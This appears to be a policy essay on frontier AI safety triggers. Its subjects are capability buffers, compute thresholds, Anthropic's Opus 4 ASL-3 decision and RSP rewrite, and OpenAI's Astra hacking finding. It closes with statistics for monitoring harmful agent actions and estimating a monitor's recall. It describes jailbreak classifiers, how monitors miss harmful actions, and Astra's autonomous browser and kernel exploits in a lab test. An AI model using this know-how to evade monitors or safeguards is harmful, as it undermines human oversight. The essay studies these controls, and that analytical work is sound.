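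- People rely heavily on AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- It can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in key fields. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. OpenAI deals with this by reassessing a model after a significant change in its conditions of use, such as letting customers train it further. A trigger that only a new model can set off would not go off when the refund agent gets access to card numbers.

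The research threshold shows that choosing a measure can be hard. One of OpenAI's measures for Critical self-improvement is met when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations will have passed before the trigger takes effect. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

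Anthropic's trigger is instead an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI has plausibly caused. If AI doubles the speed of research while progress from other sources slows by half, the overall rate stays the same and the trigger doesn't take effect. Anthropic says this is deliberate because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, but it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

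Anthropic also separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, but it stops short of promising to meet that standard whatever its rivals do. It does promise to delay development if necessary in some circumstances, such as when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.

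The EU's code of practice lets each provider write its own levels but sets conditions for them. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* calls for a safety margin and for measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Under the chapter, providers also choose trigger points at which they will run lighter evaluations. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or users' access, among other things. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

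OpenAI's tiers under the code may be too high. For hacking, the second and third tiers closely match OpenAI's own High and Critical levels, which are for harms of several hundred billion dollars or more. But OpenAI defines the risks these tiers address to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1bn in losses. A model might be able to contribute to a $1bn loss well before it could contribute to one hundreds of times larger.

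| Policy | Trigger | How the developer acts early | When the response applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability that significantly increases existing threats | Starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach the level | Mostly before release, with some controls earlier |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability that creates a new kind of threat | Adds safeguards if it forecasts that a model will reach the level | During development |
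| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Alerts on early-warning tests, and lower tracked tiers | Planning starts after an alert |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Four thresholds of ability or use | Reports on risk every three to six months, and analyses significantly more capable models separately | Varies by threshold, with no unconditional promise to meet the industry-wide standard |
| EU code | Risk tiers that each provider defines | Safety margin and lighter tests at chosen points | Before the model goes on the market, with later updates |

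### How the buffer and the interval interact

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required new tests after every fourfold rise, or after three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency, so three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make nine times the effective compute.

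Suppose a dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of *T*, and the developer has a buffer of *b*, so it acts on any model at or above *T*/*b*. A model just below that line passes the test. If effective compute can grow by a factor of *g* before the next test, the model can reach:

*g* × *T*/*b*

A model is certain to stay at or below *T* between tests only if the buffer *b* is at least *g*, the factor by which the model can grow before it is tested again. With tests at every fourfold rise, a threefold buffer lets a model get 33% past *T* before the next test. A fourfold buffer leaves no margin. A sixfold buffer keeps the model at or below two-thirds of *T*, so it could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before becoming dangerous.

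That factor of 1.5 has to cover every other source of error, including progress after training from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic had no good way to convert this progress into effective compute, so it set a time limit between evaluations instead. If progress after training is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, three months of it is a factor of 1.32, and 4 × 1.32 is 5.3, which is within a sixfold buffer. Six months of it is a factor of 1.73, and 4 × 1.73 is 6.9, which exceeds the buffer. On these figures, a developer that moved from three months to six would need to raise its buffer to about seven.

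Weak tests and slow preparation can require a much larger buffer. For example, testers might draw out only what a model with half the effective compute could do, and the stricter safeguards might take six months to build. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in that time. Leaving aside progress after training, the buffer then has to be at least 4 × 2 × 3, or 24.

At that rate of growth, a 24-fold buffer is about 17 months of progress. Applying full safeguards 17 months early would be very expensive, but the developer has two cheaper options. It could test at every doubling, which would cut the buffer to 12-fold, or build the safeguards in advance, ready to switch on, which would cut it to 8-fold, or about 11 months. The second option costs less than it seems if the developer expects to need the safeguards soon.

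If progress speeds up, a buffer measured in compute lasts for less time. If the ninefold annual growth rate doubled, by which Anthropic means 81-fold growth a year, effective compute would grow ninefold during the six months of preparation. The developer would then need a 72-fold buffer instead of a 24-fold one.

These calculations assume that abilities rise smoothly with effective compute, which they may not. The developer also has to turn the buffer into a test score. For a sixfold buffer, it needs to know how a model with one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute would score, before it has had a dangerous model for comparison.

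### What Anthropic loosened, and why

Anthropic replaced most of these numbers in October 2024. The change log in Anthropic's current policy gives its reasons.

| Rule in 2023 | Replacement in 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how further progress will affect abilities | The science of evaluation can't yet support a precise figure |
| 1% of compute spent on drawing out a model's abilities | Effort that matches what an adversary would make | Specific methods can go out of date |
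| New tests after three months of improvements | New tests after six months | The shorter interval made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Tests chosen in advance | A case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
| Ability to survive and copy itself triggers stricter safeguards | The same ability prompts more testing and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, the ability didn't need stricter safeguards |

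The 1% rule was the easiest to give up because an adversary's budget has little to do with what the developer spent on training. If a model costs $500m to train, 1% is $5m, which is far more than a lone criminal would spend and possibly less than a government would. OpenAI also sets its testing effort by the likely attacker. It tests with the strongest settings and tools available and with almost no refusals, and it says testers should consider retraining the model if the company plans to release the weights. It treats the result as a lower bound.

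Anthropic had a weaker reason to drop the sixfold buffer. Any buffer smaller than the growth between tests is too small, even though nobody can say whether the right figure is 5 or 20. A developer could have kept that growth as the minimum buffer and used judgment to decide whether to go higher.

A longer interval allows more time to prepare each test, but the model also progresses further between tests. A rushed test that draws out half of a model's ability uses up as much of the buffer as a doubling of effective compute. If three extra months of preparation would fix that, the delay is worthwhile, because the extra progress in that time is smaller, a factor of 1.3 in the earlier example. The developer only loses time if the later test is no better.

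The change to the self-copying threshold is a small example of a precautionary default working as intended. Anthropic says it wanted some threshold in place while it came to better understand the threats. It later concluded that the threshold was too low and relaxed the response.

The fourfold rule stayed in the policy until at least the 2025 version. The current policy instead requires a report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy also no longer lists specific safeguards for future levels of ability, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid.

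Each of these changes is defensible, but together they make the policy harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can ask for the date of the last test and compare it with a three-month limit, but they will find it much harder to dispute a developer's judgment that a model is "sufficiently far" below a threshold, or that a new model isn't significantly more capable.

### Training compute as a trigger

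Lawmakers have also used training compute as a trigger, which requires no test of the model. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations.

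A developer can estimate the number of operations a training run will need before it starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. A regulator can compare this estimate with the developer's hardware. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, will reach 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

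This timing is useful when the risk is unknown because the duties can begin before the first dangerous test, without agreement on how likely harm is or even which abilities to fear. Models with more training compute have generally been more capable, so the rule also covers many models with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

A training-compute threshold misses models that become capable in other ways. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match today's 3.6 × 10^25-operation model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year and 4 × 10^24 in two, which is below the EU's threshold. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers with little training compute of its own, although a rule could count the larger model's share as well. A specialised biology model may be dangerous without being large. Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model, and in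 AISI's tests, models were much better at hacking when they could use more tokens.

The rule also catches some harmless models, so the AI Act lets providers contest the classification. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also correct errors in the other direction by designating a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities and how many people use it.

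A cheap first filter saves a lot of testing. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year, of which 100 are above a low threshold and 20 are above a high one, and a full assessment costs $2m. Assessing every model would cost $2bn, compared with $200m for those above the low threshold and $40m for those above the high one. If an assessment would prevent 80% of a $500m loss, then under the break-even rule it is worth the money for any model with more than a 0.5% chance of causing that loss. The low threshold is therefore better if the average chance among the 80 models between the two thresholds is above 0.5%.

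Compute is a poor guide to what should happen after the filter. Two models with the same training compute may need different protection because one is good at biology and the other at hacking. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds to help decide which models its governance framework covers, but its preparedness framework doesn't depend on them.

### Fixed tests or an affirmative case

A developer can write a trigger so that stricter oversight applies if the model scores above a set line, or so that it applies unless someone makes an affirmative case that the model is below the trigger. Both rules lead to the same level of oversight when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is unclear, the first rule leaves the model under lighter oversight, so the public bears the risk that the test missed something. The second rule keeps the model under stricter oversight, so the developer bears the burden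 of restrictions that may be unnecessary.

Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly committed the company to treating a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI's position is less clear. Under its preparedness framework, if a model stays below the set scores on the automated tests, the company's safety advisers may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. In practice, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it describes this as "an abundance of caution", which makes it sound more like a choice than a duty.

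The better rule depends on how much harm comes from missing a dangerous model and how much from restricting a safe one. Suppose developers assess 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous ability. One rule applies stricter oversight when a fixed test detects the ability, and the test misses 6 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 4 of the safe ones. The other rule applies stricter oversight unless developers make a convincing case that the model lacks the ability. They do so for 50 of the safe models and, mistakenly, for one of the dangerous ones, which leaves 30 safe models under stricter oversight.

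| Rule | Dangerous models under light oversight | Safe models under strict oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 6 | 4 |
| Affirmative case | 1 | 30 |

Compared with the fixed test, requiring an affirmative case avoids five mistakes about dangerous models but adds 26 about safe ones. It is better if wrongly relaxing oversight costs more than 5.2 times as much as wrongly keeping it strict. Light oversight of a dangerous payments agent cost an avoidable $18m a quarter, and strict oversight of a safe one wasted $1.96m. The first cost is about nine times the second, so the payments company should require an affirmative case. If most losses were easy to reverse, the fixed test would probably be better.

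Requiring developers to make an affirmative case also gives them a reason to investigate, a benefit Sachs saw in putting the burden of proof on firms. A developer that passes a fixed test has no such reason, because a better test can only count against it.

Fixed tests are easier to enforce because an outsider can check a score against a threshold, while an affirmative case depends on someone's opinion of an argument. If lenient reviewers accepted the case for six of the 20 dangerous models, requiring an affirmative case would miss as many dangerous models as the fixed test and would probably still restrict more safe ones. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

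An affirmative case that a model lacks an ability also gets harder to make as models improve. When a developer can no longer make that case for any of its models, the trigger applies to every model, so it can't distinguish between them. The developer then has to argue that the model is safe enough with its safeguards, which is the kind of argument Anthropic's current policy calls for.

OpenAI has started to apply this idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments common in other dangerous industries. But it doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation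 or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability.

A developer can combine the two rules by letting a fixed test tighten oversight but never relax it. A score above the threshold automatically triggers the stricter safeguards, and a lenient reviewer cannot overrule it. A developer whose model scores below the threshold must still make the affirmative case. In the example, a dangerous model would have to get past both the test and the reviewer, so at most one would end up under light oversight. The affirmative case alone would put 30 safe models under strict oversight, and the test would add up to four more by wrongly flagging models whose developers had made a good case.

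## Deciding whether a model has crossed a trigger

A developer may follow its own rules carefully and still be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a trigger. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 each applied stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had the dangerous ability. OpenAI announced an answer 25 days later. Anthropic still had none after nine months, and by then it had rewritten the policy that contained the trigger.

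### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 for a model unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough from being able to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

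Anthropic explains in the model's system card that most of its tests could only rule out an ability. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold usually takes a trial with human participants, so Anthropic could clear a weak model much more easily than it could show that a strong one was dangerous.

In one trial with an especially close result, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

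| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to clear the model.

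That was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around the scores of both the internet-only group and the Opus 4 group. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a 95% range for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, gives about 1.2 to 2.5. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and released it under ASL-2.

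The trial had little chance of showing that a model was dangerous. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, this test could not have been met either, because the difference could not exceed 0.75.

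The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But the model did poorly in other key parts, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

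Anthropic had already decided to use ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown by then that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to improve them through use. That decision is one reason the uncertainty didn't delay the release.

### Narrow safeguards that stayed on

The main addition was a set of classifiers, language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards reliably enough to extract a long series of dangerous instructions. It did not try to block every fact that a textbook might contain.

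Anthropic also searched past conversations for jailbreaks, paid outsiders to report them, and planned to fix them within days or weeks. Vetted users with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. At a megabyte a second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice.

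In its announcement, Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The ASL-3 safeguards were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic said it had been improving them since their activation. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, says that the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial.

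The longer a study takes, the less the developer can save by stepping down. Suppose the safeguards cost $1m a month, the model will be in use for a year, and a study has a 30% chance of clearing the model. If the study takes one month, the expected saving is 0.3 × 11 × $1m, or $3.3m. If it takes nine months, the expected saving is $0.9m. The saving is smaller still if a stronger model has been released in the meantime, because the developer will have to keep the safeguards running for that model anyway.

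### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this conclusion on experts' assessments and a few days of internal tests. It had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI's Critical trigger applies during development, so the company had to respond before release. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of these workloads were still paused, and that safety and alignment work would be the first to move to the new environments.

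OpenAI expanded monitoring at the same time, requiring it from 7 August whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

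OpenAI's experts then ran a laboratory test in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

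OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, but the finding involved judgment. The first of the two ways to meet the definition requires working attacks on "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's results to argue for a longer investigation.

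The finding changed little, because OpenAI had already acted on the suspicion. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place and four days before it announced the finding. The announcement also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows that the model came out on 3 September.

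### What the uncertainty cost

| | Claude Opus 4 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain ability | Helping people with basic training to make weapons | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help |
| When safeguards had to apply | At release, with security for the weights | During development, then at release |
| Were they ready? | Yes, Anthropic had prepared them | Only partly, so OpenAI paused some work |
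| Time to a finding | None after nine months | 25 days |
| Main costs | Computing power, wrongly blocked requests, staff time | Paused work, heavier monitoring, a later release |

It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's total cost came from the uncertainty about Astra, because OpenAI was also repairing its systems after the Hugging Face incident. It attributes its two-week pause in some training mainly to those repairs. It says the combined work caused great cost and delays to its research.

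OpenAI's caution also had drawbacks for users. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. The monitors could also interrupt harmless work unrelated to security.

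OpenAI reached an answer much faster partly because hacking is easier to test. A model that breaks into a browser in a closed laboratory has directly demonstrated the ability, and the browser's makers can then repair the flaw. Biologists have no safe equivalent, so they have to judge from indirect tests whether a model could help someone make a real weapon. A developer should therefore expect to leave biological safeguards on for longer while it investigates, which makes it more important to limit the burden they impose.

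### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But passing the tests was not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

Suppose one model in five has a dangerous ability, and every model with that ability passes a test for it. If only 5% of the other models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 83%. If 80% of the other models pass, a pass raises it only to 24%. A 24% chance is much too high for a developer to call the model safe, and probably too low to convince a sceptical government that it is dangerous.

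Slower studies finish too late to settle the question for the newest models. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line of risk. Such a line would have to come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade the rest of the world to act.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

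ASL-3 proved practical for a company acting alone, but the next levels were much more demanding. Karnofsky says that people generally understood them to require protecting the weights against state-backed thieves, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it about as severely. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

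A company that paused on ambiguous evidence would suffer all the disadvantages of pausing while its competitors continued. Karnofsky thought it would probably look as though it were raising a false alarm. He also says that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

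Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. It replaced fixed safeguards for capability levels that are still far off with regular risk reports and recommended arguments for safety. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals with target dates, such as improving internal testing for weaknesses and monitoring all of Anthropic's internal AI development.

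*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) identifies an important change in Anthropic's starting point. The old policy began with strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker commitments, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards already in use, and it promised to keep at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

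### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it did. People made career decisions and judged Anthropic partly on the belief that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had written in its first policy, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had quoted that passage to a critic who said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

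Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had raised a similar complaint when Opus 4 came out. It reported that Anthropic had released the model without meeting a requirement about ASL-4 in its 2023 policy.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a firmer promise. Hubinger says he had claimed only that the policy's conditions were clearly stated, not that they would never change.

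The text supports Karnofsky's view that Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, but Anthropic may still have misled people. A company can reserve the right to change a policy while its staff give outsiders good reason to think it won't. Mowshowitz and Habryka don't claim that Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says it should still answer for the broken promise. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it needed it.

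In a second essay on the new text, Mowshowitz objects that it sets no condition a model must meet before release. Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong, and a company with enough at stake can usually convince itself that it is. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. Both are probably right, since a risk is easier to admit when the company doesn't have to stop, but the admission then provides less of the protection people wanted from it.

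Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They see three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more information, which is the option they prefer. They still think the rewrite makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent.

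The Astra decision is a later test of some of these arguments. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI paused work under its policy and then declared that its model had crossed the trigger, so the burden of crossing a trigger doesn't always prevent an honest finding. But OpenAI announced the finding only once it believed its safeguards were sufficient, and by then the finding no longer threatened the release. The delay lasted weeks, and a security breach had given OpenAI another strong reason to accept it. No case has yet tested whether a company would make the same admission if it expected to stop for a year.

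### If every model is under suspicion

If a developer acts whenever it can't rule out an ability, the trigger may stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI's biology tests are close to this point. The company treats Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded the set score on three of four tests, but it thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On one of these, Astra answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, below the set score of 80%. Its score rose to 90% because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they can't hide an ability. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions more often can therefore make the ability harder to rule out. Testers can avoid this by using a version that hasn't learned to refuse, as OpenAI did for some of its tests at the next level.

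Those more demanding tests can still separate models. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological ability. On one, in which a model predicts how well altered versions of a virus's shell will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as Sol's 0.529. But OpenAI says the thresholds are difficult to set for three of the four tests, and its new tests may also become too easy.

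Once all of a developer's leading models might have a dangerous ability, the right default may be to run a low-cost classifier on every one, just as every bank branch has an alarm. The developer can then work on the safeguards instead of spending months trying to establish whether a model is just above or below a trigger when the answer would not change its protection.

### What uncertainty can justify

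The other objection, which Anthropic raised about its own approach, is that uncertainty gives a developer a weak case for asking anyone else to act. A company can add safeguards because it isn't sure, but a government that must justify a burdensome restriction to voters or a court will want positive evidence of danger.

Developers may not need such a strong case for cheap measures. Anthropic reports that some other companies adopted biological classifiers similar to its own, even though nobody had shown that the risk was high. Karnofsky finds that lawmakers are much more willing to require practices that developers already follow. A company that shows a safeguard is affordable can therefore make it easier for lawmakers to require, even without showing that the safeguard was necessary.

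More expensive measures are harder to justify, and the break-even rule shows by how much. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a dangerous ability could cause a $100bn loss within a year.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for one subject | $20m | 50% | 0.04% |
| A short pause to install safeguards | $500m | 50% | 1% |
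| One developer stops for a year | $20bn | 10%, because others continue | Above 100% |
| All developers stop for a year | $60bn | 90% | 67% |

"Cannot rule out" might mean a 0.1% or a 20% probability of loss. Either justifies the classifiers, but only the higher one justifies the short pause, and neither justifies a year-long stop. For a developer acting alone, a year-long stop would not be justified even if the loss were certain, because the developer would spend $20bn to prevent $10bn of losses. This is roughly Karnofsky's argument against a fixed promise to pause.

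The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is $10tn instead of $100bn, stopping alone breaks even at 2% and a joint stop at about 0.7%. Someone who thinks the danger includes human extinction can accept every other figure in the table and still want developers to stop while the evidence is ambiguous. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" an ability should therefore also give its ranges for the probability and size of the harm, because outsiders need both to judge whether its response is proportionate.

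## Monitoring a system in use so that its risk can be estimated

Once a system is in use, its developer can narrow the estimated range for the probability of harm, but only if monitoring measures how often harm occurs as well as stopping it. Reviewers should look for harm where they most expect to find it in order to stop it, but they also have to check actions they have no reason to suspect in order to measure its frequency.

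### Suspicious actions and random ones

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions in a month and 800 of them are harmful, although nobody knows that figure. A detector flags 5,000 actions as suspicious, including 400 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read every flagged action and recognise three-quarters of the harmful ones, so they find 300. If they had instead read 10,000 randomly chosen actions, they would have found about six. Reviewing flagged actions is better for stopping harm, since it finds fifty times as many harmful actions with half the reading.

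The 300 harmful actions that reviewers find are a poor guide to the agent's risk, though. Reviewers find harm in 6% of flagged actions, which is 75 times the agent's true rate of 0.08%. A manager who takes 300 as the monthly total will overlook the other 500. The count also depends on the detector's settings. If engineers make the detector less sensitive, so that it flags only 300 of the harmful actions, reviewers will find 225, and the agent will look 25% safer even though it hasn't changed.

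A random sample avoids this problem because every action has the same chance of selection, whether or not the detector flagged it.

### A worked estimate

Now suppose the company knows only what its reviewers report. They check 10,000 of the 1,000,000 actions at random and find 6 harmful ones. To measure recall, a colleague has planted 100 further actions, all known to be harmful, in the same queue. The reviewers detect 75 of them. The estimated rate of harm is:

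6/10,000 ÷ 0.75 = 0.0008

That is about 800 harmful actions in the month.

Six is a small count, and chance could produce it if the true average were anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1 (the usual 95% limits). Multiplying those limits by 100, because reviewers checked 1% of the actions, and dividing by the recall of 0.75 gives an interval of about 290 to 1,740. The recall is uncertain too, since a true recall anywhere from about 65% to 83% could plausibly produce 75 detections out of 100, but allowing for that moves each end of the interval by only about 1%. A larger sample would help much more. If the company checked 40,000 actions and found 24 harmful ones, the interval would shrink to between 510 and 1,190. The extra checks would take 500 hours at one minute each.

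All of this assumes that planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, but they are probably easier, because the people who invent them tend to think of the same harms as the reviewers.

| Recall on real harmful actions | Estimated total | 95% interval, if that recall is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, as for planted cases | 800 | 290 to 1,740 |
| 50% | 1,200 | 440 to 2,610 |
| 25% | 2,400 | 880 to 5,220 |

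A larger sample narrows the estimated range but doesn't correct this error. If real recall is 25%, the company that found 24 harmful actions in 40,000 will pay for 500 hours of extra review and report a total between 510 and 1,190, when the best estimate is 2,400.

Real harmful actions discovered by means other than the monitor, such as a complaint, make better test cases than invented ones, but they overrepresent harms that people notice. For example, AINews reported that an early OpenAI monitoring system running on GPT-5.4 identified every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence of the system's recall for incidents that people tend to miss.

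The company can also estimate recall without planting anything, by having two people review the same sample separately. If each finds six harmful actions and four are the same, the second reviewer has found four of the first reviewer's six. That suggests a recall of two-thirds, so the sample contains about nine harmful actions. But some actions will be hard for both reviewers to recognise, so nine is more of a minimum than a best guess.

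### Using the two kinds of review together

A company can combine flagged and random review by reading all 5,000 flagged actions and a random 10,000 of the remaining 995,000. In the example, reviewers would expect to find 300 harmful actions among the flagged ones and 3 in the random sample. Correcting for recall and sample size raises these counts to about 400 each. The total is again 800, but the interval narrows to roughly 480 to 1,560 because the company has counted half of the harm almost directly.

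The sample of unflagged actions also shows that the detector misses about half of all harmful actions, which the company could not have learned by reading only the flagged actions. Reviewers should not know which actions the detector flagged, or they may read the others less carefully.

Random review is of little use for very rare harms. If only 10 actions in a million are harmful, reviewers who check 10,000 actions a month will find a harmful one about every 13 months. If they find none in a month, the rule of three shows only that the total is probably below 400 in a million. For harms that are both rare and severe, the company has to rely on targeted review and planted cases.

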